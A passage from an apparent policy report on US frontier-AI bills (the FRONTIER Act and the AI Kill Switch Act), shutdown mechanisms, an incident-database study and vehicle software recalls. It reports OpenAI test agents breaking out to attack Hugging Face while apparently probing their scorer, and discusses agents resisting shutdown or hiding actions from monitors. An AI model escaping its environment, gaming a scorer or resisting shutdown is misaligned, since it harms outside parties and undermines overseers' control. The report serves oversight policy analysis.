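An order also covers modified versions of the suspended model and later models trained largely on its outputs. This stops a developer from renaming a slightly altered model and putting it back on sale. But the order binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. An unaffiliated person who had already downloaded an open-weight model could therefore keep running it independently. The bill also doesn't require developers to build a working shutdown mechanism, which is the subject of another House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act.

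Breaking an order carries a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation, and each day counts as a new violation. A year of daily violations could therefore bring up to $3.65 billion in penalties, but a company might still earn more than that from a leading model. Defying an order would still be a poor strategy, because a court that found a violation would have to order the company to comply, and anyone who wilfully broke an order could face up to ten years in prison.

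Section 8 would also be the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Congress apparently wants to prevent another improvised shutdown, but the rule applies only when officials give that reason. A future secretary could cite the risk of foreign military use, as Howard Lutnick did in June, deny that a catastrophe was imminent, and use export law without a hearing. An official with weak evidence of catastrophe would then have more freedom than one with strong evidence. Congress could close this gap by applying Section 8's safeguards whichever law officials use.

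### Immunity for verifiers

Victims of a catastrophe could sue the developer, but a licensed verifier would be immune from claims over a catastrophic risk in a model it had assessed. The only exception would be for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. A verifier that followed the bill and the department's rules could not be guilty of wilful misconduct.

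Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reports that Fathom was promoting a different arrangement to state legislators that year, one that would give AI companies some legal immunity if they proved that they met safety standards. The FRONTIER Act protects only the verifiers. That is a better choice, because developers control the danger and can afford to pay for the damage. A small verifier could hardly insure itself against a billion-dollar claim, so few organisations might apply for a licence without some protection.

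The immunity still goes further than it needs to. A hospital chain that lost $2 billion in a cyberattack could not recover anything from a verifier that had knowingly lied about the model, because the exception doesn't cover financial losses. The bill forbids verifiers from lying, and the department could revoke the licence of one that did, but the bill sets no fine for it. Congress could cap what a careless verifier owes and leave a dishonest one fully liable.

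### The office and the state laws

Nearly all of this work would fall to the new Under Secretary, whose office the bill creates only in one line of its definitions. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* contrasts this with the June draft, which authorised $100 million a year for CAISI and let it pay technical experts more than ordinary civil servants. The FRONTIER Act authorises no money and doesn't mention CAISI. The Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary without the Senate confirmation that other under secretaries of commerce need. The office would have 180 days to write rules for safety frameworks, verifiers and model changes, which seems very optimistic for an agency that must first hire its staff.

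Delay matters because the bill would displace state laws on catastrophic risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. ARI objects that this would happen at once, while the market for verifiers would take years to develop. The bill's deadlines support the objection. The department would have 180 days to set up incident reporting, and developers would have a year to publish frameworks. Very large developers would have a year from the first suitable licence to hire a verifier. If the department issued that licence on day 180, a developer could wait until about 18 months after the law passed to hire one, and the first report might come six months later. In the meantime, Illinois could not enforce its audit requirement. AVERI, an AI auditing institute, wants state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements are ready, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *What They're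 Saying*.

It is unclear which state laws the bill would block. It forbids states to adopt or enforce laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers. California could argue that SB 53 is not new because it predates the bill, but the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets. A state might still be able to create a power to shut a model down, because that falls outside the three subjects, but a court could find that it conflicted with section 8.

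In return, state attorneys general could receive the federal reports and sue developers under the federal law. The new bill leaves out the June draft's whistleblower protection for employees. ARI also objects that the limit on states no longer expires after three years. Even so, Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who had called the draft "net-negative as written", described the FRONTIER Act as the best AI safety bill anyone had introduced. Trahan's reworked version would override only weaker state laws. That would preserve stricter audits such as those in Illinois, but developers would lose the single national standard that Obernolte has promised them.

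## The AI Kill Switch Act and what it takes to stop a deployed model

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI announced that its agents had carried out that month's attack on Hugging Face, the model download site. Two days later Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House of Representatives. The bill would require large AI companies to keep a working way to shut down their models and let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to use it.

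### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well its most advanced models could attack computer systems. To see their full ability, it had switched off the safety classifiers it uses in its products, according to ANI's *OpenAI, Hugging Face tighten safeguards after AI model exploits vulnerabilities*. The escaped agents spent a weekend moving through several of Hugging Face's internal systems. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breached by autonomous AI agent* (2026) reports that they reached some internal datasets and credentials. When Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, it had seen no sign that the agents had altered the models it hosts for the public.

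OpenAI first said the agents had been looking for the answers to their test. Perez notes that METR and Redwood Research later concluded that the agents were mostly trying to find out how the automated scorer worked. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes the intrusion mainly to a research model that the company used only internally.

Hugging Face ended the attack itself. Its monitoring system, which uses a language model to pick out serious alerts, detected the intruder. Staff then blocked the intruder's access, rebuilt the affected machines and began replacing credentials. They used their own AI agents to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. Commercial frontier models refused some requests because the log contained real attack code, so Hugging Face did the analysis with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, on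 its own servers.

A government shutdown order would have come too late to stop the attack on Hugging Face. The company stopped it four days before OpenAI traced the agents responsible. Hugging Face suspected a frontier laboratory, as its co-founder Clement Delangue said afterwards in Gokmen's *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing, carried out cyberattack* (2026), but officials would not have known which company to send an order to until OpenAI traced the agents. OpenAI says its own security team had noticed unusual activity, so OpenAI was better placed to act than any official.

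### What companies would have to build

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the Department of Homeland Security would have 90 days to write rules, acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA. The rules would require a company to be able to do four things:

- stop inference, which means running a trained model to produce output
- end users' access
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that the company or the Secretary considers risky
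- shut the system down

The Secretary must also consider requiring milder steps when there is evidence of a credible risk. A company might slow the model down, reduce its computing power, disable one of its capabilities, or move the work that depends on it to a backup system or an earlier version. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* lists some of these steps among the requirements, but the bill only tells the Secretary to consider them. With 90 days to write the rules, the department might require only the four basic abilities.

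The bill applies to AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop, at US cloud prices, and that the company offers to others through an API, a hosted service or something similar. The company must also have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year. Companies would have to report an incident within 15 days of learning of it.

The forerunner of the Kill Switch Act was SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. It would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" covering the training run, the model and every modified version under their control. Operators of large computing clusters would also have needed a shutdown capability in some circumstances. Developers would have had to state in advance when they would shut a model down, and to consider whether doing so might disrupt critical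 infrastructure. According to Perez, the Kill Switch Act is the first American proposal to add a public power to stop a running system.

For hosted models, companies can already do most of what the bill would require. In June, Anthropic took two models offline within hours. But Perez finds that none of the safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI commits the developer to keeping that ability or provides for stopping a model that is already running.

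Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, worries that a legal duty would create "a sort of false baseline of safety". In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he argues that companies would do only what the government's standard requires, when they might otherwise have competed to be safer. This can happen with any minimum standard, but the companies' frameworks show little sign of competition over shutdown, so a minimum would probably improve on what they promise now. By contrast, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group that supports the bill, expects customers to trust agents with more important work if developers can reliably stop them.

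The duty has two weak points. The bill doesn't require companies to rehearse a shutdown, and it excuses a violation that results from a "technical defect" if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. A kill switch that fails in an emergency will probably fail because of such a defect, so the bill, read literally, would let the company avoid a fine by repairing the switch in that time.

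### The order and its review

The Secretary may issue an emergency order after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred and consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The order must be proportionate to the incident. The company must carry it out, because the bill gives officials no way to shut down a model themselves. As soon as practicable, the company must also preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users where it can, and confirm that it has complied. Officials must then verify compliance through an audit, operating data, an on-site inspection or another forensic review. They can also subpoena documents and witnesses.

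Preserving the weights lets investigators study what went wrong and lets the company restore the model if the order was a mistake. It also means a dangerous model continues to exist, and the bill doesn't say how the company must guard it.

The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force in the meantime. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request is denied. The company can also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. The company would therefore have the department's decision within about a week, much sooner than under the FRONTIER Act, but the official who issued the order would be the one reviewing it.

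An order has no expiry date, and the Secretary need not say what the company must do to have it lifted, so the company would have to negotiate, as Anthropic did in June. The Federal Aviation Administration handled this better after two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed. It grounded the aircraft in 2019 and let each one fly again once its operator had completed a published list of corrections, as Perez recounts.

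### Fines against revenue

The department could fine a company up to $2 million for each day it breaks the rules and up to $20 million for each day it disobeys an emergency order. It must first give the company notice and an opportunity for a hearing. A company that only just meets the revenue test earns

$$\frac{\$500\text{ million}}{365} \approx \$1.37\text{ million}$$

a day from the technology. The lower fine would already exceed that, and the higher one is almost 15 times as much. Twenty-five days of disobedience could cost the company a whole year's revenue from the product.

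The fine is less of a deterrent for a company with a very popular model. A company with annual revenue of $7.3 billion takes in $20 million a day, which equals the maximum daily fine. At $20 billion a year, it would take in about $55 million a day and could pay the maximum fine with almost two-thirds of its revenue left, before other costs. But the Secretary can also ask the Attorney General to sue, and defying a court's injunction would be much riskier than paying a daily fine.

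### Whether the bill fits the incidents of 2026

The bill's sponsors say it addresses the problems behind both the Hugging Face break-in and the June order against Anthropic (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026), but its text probably covers neither.

A covered incident is one in which an AI system does at least one of the following:

- interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down
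- causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage through conduct that its developer or operator did not intend
- hides a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario

None of these counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave in order to test it. OpenAI's agents were taking part in a structured test, so the company would have a strong argument that the incident was exempt. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) raises the same doubt.

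The department could reply that the test ended when the agents got out. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in "a controlled environment", and another company's servers are not one. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", which might cover everything the agents did until OpenAI ended the exercise.

OpenAI could also say that its agents pursued the goal it gave them, but in a way it didn't intend. Thierer describes the incident similarly, as a system that "was directed to do something, and then did it". An agent that breaks into another company to finish its task is out of control in any ordinary sense. The department could point to the bill's examples of loss of control, which include subverting a monitoring mechanism, but the main definition refers only to unintended goals.

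OpenAI didn't offer the research model to customers, so the model earned nothing and couldn't meet the tests for coverage on its own. The company might still be covered because of its commercial products, and the shutdown duty extends to any "covered technology of such covered entity".

The Act fits the Anthropic case even less well. Officials worried about a jailbreak that a person could use, and nobody alleged that Fable 5 had resisted shutdown, hidden anything or pursued a goal of its own. Fable 5 also came out in June 2026, so it had no revenue in 2025. If the revenue test applies to each model separately, it exempts every new frontier model until the calendar year after the model has earned $500 million. To close this gap, the department would have to treat successive models as one technology.

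The bill fits the Hugging Face case poorly because it was drafted before the attack became public. Its text carries a drafting stamp of 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack. Reason's complaint about a "knee-jerk reaction to a single incident" may therefore apply to the publicity, but not to the text. Congress could improve the fit by counting any test as an incident once the AI system affects computers outside the test environment.

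Even with that change, officials could issue an order only after an incident, whereas the FRONTIER Act would allow one on a prediction of catastrophe. The order power is narrower than Brad Carson, the president of ARI, suggested when he praised the Kill Switch Act for letting the government act when a model "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". The incident would not have to be a disaster, since a model hiding its actions from a monitoring system would be enough. But officials could do nothing about a model that evaluators had found to be dangerous if it had so far behaved well.

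Lieu wants the House to pass the bill before the current Congress ends on 3 January, but in early December it was still in the Homeland Security Committee. He will be in a stronger position afterwards as chair of the House Democratic caucus. The Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) lists a kill switch among the leading proposals, but finds no clear consensus on which could become law.

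### What a stop has to reach

A popular model runs in many places, and a company that shuts down its own servers reaches only some of them.

| What has to stop | How to stop it | What the bill would do |
|---|---|---|
| Copies on the developer's servers | The developer stops answering requests | Covers them directly |
| Copies that a cloud company hosts and resells | The developer or the cloud company ends access | Covers the cloud company only if it meets the tests itself |
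| Customers' products built on a hosted model | They lose the model when access ends | Covers few customers directly |
| Agents already at work | Someone cuts off their tools or shuts down the server that runs their program | Covers the model, but not every server or tool |
| Downloaded weights | Each holder stops running its copy | Has no practical way to reach them |
| Payments, messages and deletions already made | Someone reverses them one by one, where possible | Does not cover them |

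Stopping a model offered through cloud resellers is mostly a matter of contracts. If a reseller runs the model on its own machines, the developer needs a technical means or a contractual right to cut it off. The bill's rules could require developers to have either, but the text doesn't mention resellers.

Agents are harder to stop because the model is only one part of them. An agent also has a program that sends requests to the model and carries out its instructions using tools such as a browser or a payment service. The program often runs on another company's server. Perez identifies six places to intervene: the model, the connections to tools, the program's server, the model's servers, the chips and the power supply. None is sufficient alone. If the developer stops the model, the program may still carry out instructions it has already received. If the customer blocks one tool, the agent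 may find another. Cutting the power may destroy records that investigators need. The July attack added a seventh, the channel the agents used to exchange more than 70,000 messages.

Perez's survey found no law in force that covers the chips, the power supply or the servers that run the agent's program. Some researchers propose chips that would stop working unless a manufacturer or regulator regularly renewed their licence. Somebody would then have to decide to keep a system running, whereas now somebody usually has to decide to stop it. The scheme would also give whoever renewed the licences enormous power, and it would not affect chips already in use.

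A capable agent may also resist being shut down, even if nobody gave it that aim, because almost any goal is easier to achieve if the agent stays switched on. The computer scientists Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong showed that a system trained by reward can learn to avoid interruptions, or to seek them, and that only some training methods prevent this. Perez therefore wants the shutdown mechanism to work without the agent's cooperation. The mechanism must also check that a command is genuine, because otherwise an attacker could use it to shut down a competitor's or a hospital's software.

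Perez suggests delaying actions that nobody can undo once they are complete, such as trades. A bank could hold an agent's transfer for a while before settling it, and a company could keep deleted files recoverable. This would slow agents down, so it suits only actions that could do serious damage.

Downloaded weights are the clearest limit on a regulator's power to stop a deployed model, partly because an outsider can't easily confirm that someone has deleted a copy. In 2021, the Federal Trade Commission required the photo app company Everalbum to delete face-recognition models and relied on the company's sworn statement that it had done so. An order to thousands of unknown users would not produce even sworn statements.

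The bill is unclear about what this means for developers of open-weight models. A company that only publishes weights may not be covered, because it doesn't offer the model through an API or hosted service. If it also runs a large hosted service, it must be able to "shut down such technology", and it can't do that for downloaded copies. A strict department could conclude that such a company may not release weights at all. SB 1047 avoided this problem by limiting the duty to copies under the developer's control. The Kill Switch Act should do the same unless Congress intends to restrict open weights. The July attack is a reason for caution about such a restriction, since Hugging Face's investigators relied on an open-weight model when the hosted ones refused to help.

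### Services that depend on the model

Stopping a system can do harm if it interrupts something important. Perez gives the example of an oil train parked on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, in July 2013. Firefighters fighting a locomotive fire shut off the engine, as railway instructions directed. No locomotive was then supplying the air brakes, which slowly lost pressure. The train rolled into the town, and the fire and explosions killed 47 people. Shutting down an AI agent could likewise cause harm if the agent controlled equipment that needed continuous attention.

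The bill deals with this only in part. The Secretary must consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when writing the rules. When issuing an emergency order, the Secretary must weigh the incident, but the bill doesn't mention the people who depend on the model. The company notifies users only after it receives the order, so a hospital might learn of the shutdown when its software stops working.

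Switching to an earlier version would often be the best answer, and the disruption in June was limited because Anthropic's other models stayed online. But this works only if the developer keeps the old version ready and that version doesn't have the same fault. Perez would also require hospitals, banks and utilities to be able to provide a minimum service without AI, such as sorting patients by urgency or authorising payments. That seems a sensible precaution against ordinary outages too.

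### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Perez also tried to measure how often anyone interrupts an AI system that is doing harm, using the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near-harms. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately coded 1,400 incidents for whether AI was central to the harm, what, if anything, stopped the system, and whether it could have been stopped. Perez resolved differences between the two sets of codes personally or by rules fixed in advance, and excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental.

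Nothing stopped the system in 972 of the remaining 1,213 incidents, or about 80%. In 340 of the 972, a stop was available but no one used it. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but either the legal authority or the technical means was missing.

| Incidents in which a stop was possible but missing | Legal authority missing | Technical means missing |
|---|---|---|
| All 632 | 80% | 20% |
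| Economic harm | 92% | 8% |
| Harm to society | 90% | 10% |
| Harm through false or abusive information | 83% | 17% |
| Physical harm | 20% | 80% |
| Any harm by a highly autonomous system | 14% | 86% |

Of the 241 cases in which someone stopped the system, only 32 relied on a built-in technical cutoff. Companies, agencies, courts and infrastructure providers stopped the rest. On these figures, a power to order shutdowns would help with most recorded harms, while a duty to build the means of shutdown matters more for autonomous systems. The bill contains both. The evidence on autonomous systems is limited because only 30 of them lacked the technical means of shutdown. Of those, 23 were vehicles or robots and six were software agents, the kind of system that attacked Hugging Face.

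Perez also counts a stop only if it interrupts the harm, so the 80% figure includes systems that were withdrawn afterwards. When a security robot ran into a small child at a Californian shopping mall in 2016, the mall took its robots out of service within days, but the study records no stop. The figure is therefore not the share of harmful systems that stayed in use. The database probably also misses many systems that were stopped quietly before they did any damage.

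The coding is uncertain too. The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in 80% of incidents, but they agreed on whether a stop was possible in only 60%. Perez checked 24 of the harder cases on which they agreed and changed five. The results depend heavily on one rule, which treats deepfakes and similar content on platforms as a legal gap. Claude cited that rule in 331 of the 506 incidents that lacked legal authority. Without those 331 incidents, the share lacking legal authority falls from 80% to 58%.

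Perez's survey of forty laws, standards and company policies found binding stop requirements in only seven: the EU's AI Act, a California law on labelling AI content, two sets of Chinese rules, two Korean laws and Vietnam's AI law. The low number partly reflects the selection, since more than a quarter of the forty are technical standards, company policies or international texts, most of which have no legal force. Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, divides responsibility most clearly. After a serious incident, developers must fix, suspend or recall the system, and officials can also require a suspension or recall. But none of the seven fully specifies how several companies should coordinate a stop, what they must preserve, or when the system may return to service. The Kill Switch Act would settle only what companies must preserve.

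## Recalls of driving software in the United States

American regulators already handle recalls of AI software that drives cars. Since 2023, Cruise, Tesla and Waymo have recalled driving software, mostly by sending an update to cars that stayed on the road. Officials could demand records from these companies and, as a last resort, order a recall, much as the FRONTIER Act would allow for frontier models.

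### How a vehicle recall works

Car makers don't need approval before they sell a new model in the United States. They certify that it meets federal standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can check afterwards. On 3 September 2026 Tesla began commercial service in Austin with the Cybercab, which has no conventional steering wheel or brake pedal. NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla's certification the same day, according to its *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026).

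The recall process usually starts with the maker. Under section 30118 of the U.S. Code (2015), a maker that learns of a defect and decides in good faith that it affects safety must notify owners and fix it. It must also report the defect to NHTSA within five working days. A company could avoid this duty by never deciding that it has a safety defect, so NHTSA has the power to investigate, demand documents and test cars itself.

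If NHTSA initially decides that there is a defect, *49 USC 30118* requires it to publish the decision and give the maker the information behind it. The maker can then present its case. If NHTSA still finds a defect, it must order the maker to notify owners and provide a remedy. The maker can challenge the order in federal court, but *49 USC 30121* lets NHTSA require it to warn owners about the alleged defect in the meantime.

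Very few cases get that far, because both sides have reasons to settle. A manufacturer that files its own recall can describe the defect in its own words, design the remedy and avoid a public finding against it. NHTSA gets the cars fixed without proving its case to a judge. The recall is called "voluntary" even if the manufacturer agreed only because it expected an order.

### Cruise and the video

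On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact, and the taxi started to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

The next day, Cruise met with California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, and played a video of the crash. The DMV said the footage it saw ended when the car first stopped, and it learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise insisted it had shown the whole video. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that staff had tried to play all of it but that a bad internet connection had probably interfered. The staff knew about the dragging but didn't mention it at the meeting.

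The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, 22 days after the crash, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped driverless trips nationwide two days later. In early November it recalled the software in all 950 of its cars so that a car would stay stopped after a similar crash. The permit suspension and Cruise's own pause had already taken the driverless cars off the road, so the recall had no immediate safety benefit.

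Cruise estimated that, without the fix, a crash with a similar risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Testing before release could easily miss a fault that rare, so this case supports a power to act after release more than it supports prior approval.

The fines for misleading officials were small. In 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million for incomplete crash reports. It also admitted in a criminal case to submitting a false report and agreed to a $500,000 fine. Losing its permits cost it far more, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December. Inspectors could avoid this kind of dispute by demanding a copy of the raw recording, or of an AI developer's logs, instead of relying on what the company shows them.

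### Tesla and the two million cars

Tesla's Autopilot steers and controls speed, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in August 2021 after 11 incidents involving stationary emergency vehicles. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) reports that investigators reviewed 956 reported crashes and set aside 489 for reasons such as insufficient data or another driver being at fault. The remaining 467 included 13 fatal crashes.

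Investigators then asked whether an attentive driver could have avoided these crashes. They had enough data on 109 head-on crashes to measure how long the hazard had been visible, and in 59 of them it had been visible for at least five seconds, according to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024). They also compared Autopilot with other makers' systems and found Tesla to be an "industry outlier" because Autopilot did a lot of the driving but little to make sure that the driver was paying attention.

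NHTSA began discussing its tentative conclusions with Tesla in October 2023 and made clear that it expected a voluntary recall. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) states that the company did not agree with the agency's analysis but chose a recall "in the interest of resolving" the investigation. The recall covered 2,031,220 cars. Tesla filed the report on 12 December, 28 months after the investigation began.

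The repair itself was quick, and no owner had to visit a garage. Tesla's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that about 90% of the cars had the update by the first quarterly report, in spring 2024, and almost 99% had it by the end of 2025. The figures don't measure whether drivers now pay more attention.

NHTSA soon doubted Tesla's Autopilot update, and in April 2024 it opened a "recall query", an inquiry into whether a remedy works. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes in cars that already had the update. The agency's preliminary tests, with the cabin camera covered, found no difference between cars with and without the update in when the warnings began. One part of the remedy was meant to stop drivers thinking that Autopilot was still steering when it wasn't. In cars already on the road, this feature was off unless the owner turned it on, and the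 driver could turn it off again while driving.

NHTSA could not tell from twenty crashes alone whether the update had failed, because there might have been many more without it. It also needed to know how far people had driven with Autopilot on, with and without the update. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) demands those distances week by week, along with Tesla's internal communications about the recall and the reasons for each part of the remedy. Tesla had eight weeks to reply.

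An incomplete or late answer could cost Tesla up to $27,168 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $135.8 million for a related series of violations. A single violation would take

$$\frac{\$135{,}828{,}178}{\$27{,}168} \approx 5{,}000\text{ days},$$

or almost 14 years, to reach the maximum. Even the maximum is less than 0.2% of Tesla's 2023 revenue, far below the EU's 3% ceiling for model developers. NHTSA can also ask a court to enforce its demand, which is probably the more serious threat.

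The agency also asked why Tesla had released other updates for related types of crash without including them in the recall. A company that can update its product overnight can fix a danger without admitting it existed. NHTSA sometimes accepts such fixes. In April 2026 it closed an investigation of about 2.59 million Teslas with a remote parking feature that had caused minor collisions, partly because Tesla had already updated the software, according to CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature*. That seems reasonable when the collisions are minor. But if regulators of AI models let developers fix serious faults quietly, outsiders could not check the fixes or learn from the faults.

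### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, owns all its cars and can update them at any time. In September 2025 it widely deployed a software release that changed how its cars predict what other road users will do. Afterwards, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing, because its software determined that it was blocking the bus. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that the feature for keeping out of the way of buses predated the release and had not caused this behaviour before. A regulator that had approved the earlier version would have had to test the new release to catch the problem.

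The first known case of a Waymo car driving around a stopped school bus was on 22 September. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that media reports prompted the agency to open an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's engineers found the cause that month and updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The head of NHTSA's defects office emailed Waymo to ask whether it would file a recall for any fix. Waymo filed one on 10 December, more than three weeks after finishing the updates.

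A recall filed after the repair still creates a public account of the fault and a claim that officials can test. Waymo's claim to have repaired the fault soon looked doubtful. Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, reports that the Austin school district, which had cameras on its buses, had documented 23 illegal passes by late January, some of them after the update. Waymo had declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The district's cameras gave investigators evidence independent of the company, which California's officials had lacked when Cruise played them its video.

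One of the later incidents had a different cause, a remote worker's mistake. On 12 January 2026 an empty Waymo stopped for a school bus in Austin and asked a worker in Michigan whether the bus had its signals on. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the federal crash investigators, notes that five other vehicles also passed the bus. The update had changed how the car weighed blocking a bus against staying put, so it could not prevent this kind of mistake. A safety test of an AI system should therefore include the staff who supervise it.

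In November 2026, almost a year after the update, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo cars because most of the known incidents had happened after the update. Waymo says it has had no citations over school buses since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. If so, Waymo may have solved the problem months before NHTSA formally asked whether the update had worked.

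By then Waymo had filed several more recalls. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes the latest two, each of which appears to cover the whole fleet.

| Recall | Problem | Cars | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Driving past stopped school buses | 3,067 | Software update, finished before the recall |
| May 2026 | Driving into standing water | Over 3,000 | Tighter weather limits while Waymo developed a fix |
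| June 2026 | Entering freeway construction zones | 3,871 | Limits on freeway driving while Waymo developed a fix |
| November 2026 | Entering closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | No freeway trips while Waymo works on a fix |
| November 2026 | Not staying stopped for police hand signals | 4,488 | Software update, finished before the recall |

California acted before Waymo filed the November recalls. On 5 November three Waymos drove into a freeway construction zone, and the next day another tried to get past Highway Patrol cars that were slowing traffic. On 11 November the DMV called Waymo's driverless cars an "imminent hazard" and barred them from every freeway in the state, although nobody had been hurt. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that similar incidents in May had already led to corrective measures, which evidently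 failed. Waymo kept operating on ordinary streets and voluntarily suspended freeway trips in other states.

The DMV could move within days because Waymo needs its permission to operate, and the ban stays until Waymo shows that its corrections work. In the federal cases, Tesla and Waymo applied their remedies first, and NHTSA examined the results later. California's rule would be safer for a dangerous AI model, but the regulator would need enough testers to judge the company's evidence promptly. Otherwise, a cautious official could keep a repaired model offline for months.

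### The food regulator's recall power

In 2011, Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the power to order recalls of most foods, but the agency almost never uses it formally. Before ordering a recall, the FDA must find a reasonable probability that a food is contaminated or has an undeclared allergen, and that it will cause serious harm or death. It must also first invite the company to recall the food voluntarily. If the company refuses, the FDA can order it to stop distribution at once, but must offer a hearing within two days.

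The agency took more than seven years to issue its first recall order. In April 2018 it ordered Triangle Pharmanaturals, a Nevada company, to recall supplements contaminated with salmonella after the company refused to cooperate. It had begun the process against two other companies in 2013, but both recalled their products without an order.

Counting orders would therefore understate the effect of the power. Not every voluntary recall was due to the power, though, because food companies had often recalled products at the FDA's request before 2011 to protect their customers and avoid lawsuits. The new law made the most difference with companies that would otherwise have refused.

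A regulator that always negotiates may also settle for too little. Tesla designed a remedy that owners could partly switch off, and NHTSA accepted the recall before establishing that the remedy worked. The agency might have got a stronger remedy by threatening a formal order, but it would have risked a long court case while the cars remained unrepaired.

The June order against Anthropic similarly followed a request, but it was issued without a recall law or a hearing. A statutory power might be worthwhile even if it went unused for years, as long as developers knew what evidence would lead to an order and believed officials could enforce it.

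### How far the comparison goes

A developer of a hosted model is in much the same position as Waymo, and there are few enough leading developers for one agency to know them all. The freeway ban also shows that a recall does not have to remove the whole product. A regulator could order a developer to disable one dangerous ability and leave the rest of the model available. The order would not affect open weights that people had already downloaded.

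A bigger difference is the evidence available to regulators. NHTSA has police reports, crash recorders and an order requiring companies to report certain crashes, and it can compare crashes with miles driven. Even this evidence is incomplete, because Tesla's automatic data mostly covered crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and airbags deploy in only 18% of police-reported crashes. Nobody has comparable statistics for general-purpose models. A person who gets help with a cyberattack from a chatbot won't report it, and OpenAI took days to notice that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. An AI regulator would need mandatory incident reports and a right to see logs before its recall power could work as well as NHTSA's.

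Defects are also harder to define in AI models than in driving software. A robotaxi that passes a school bus with flashing lights has broken a traffic law, and Waymo recalled its software over this even though human drivers often do the same. No comparable rule existed to settle the dispute over Fable 5's jailbreak in June. The Autopilot case offers a partial answer, because NHTSA treated foreseeable misuse as part of the defect. Jailbreaking is also misuse, but every model can be jailbroken, so a law would still have to specify how much harm a jailbreak must make possible before officials can act.

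Finally, vehicle regulation relies on evidence from accidents. NHTSA needed data from hundreds of crashes to make its case against Autopilot, and it could wait for that data because each crash was limited to one stretch of road. Waiting for a pattern would be indefensible if a single failure could kill thousands of people. A regulator would then have to act on tests and near-misses, as the DMV did when it closed the freeways to Waymo before anyone was hurt.

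## What studies of inspections in other industries found

Safety inspectors often go where there has just been an accident or a complaint, so the companies they visit tend to have worse records than the ones they don't. Injury rates also usually fall after a bad year, whether or not an inspector comes. To find out whether inspection itself changes what companies do, researchers need a regulator that picks some of its targets at random. Workplace safety and pollution regulators have done this, but no regulator has tried it with AI developers.

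### Workplace safety

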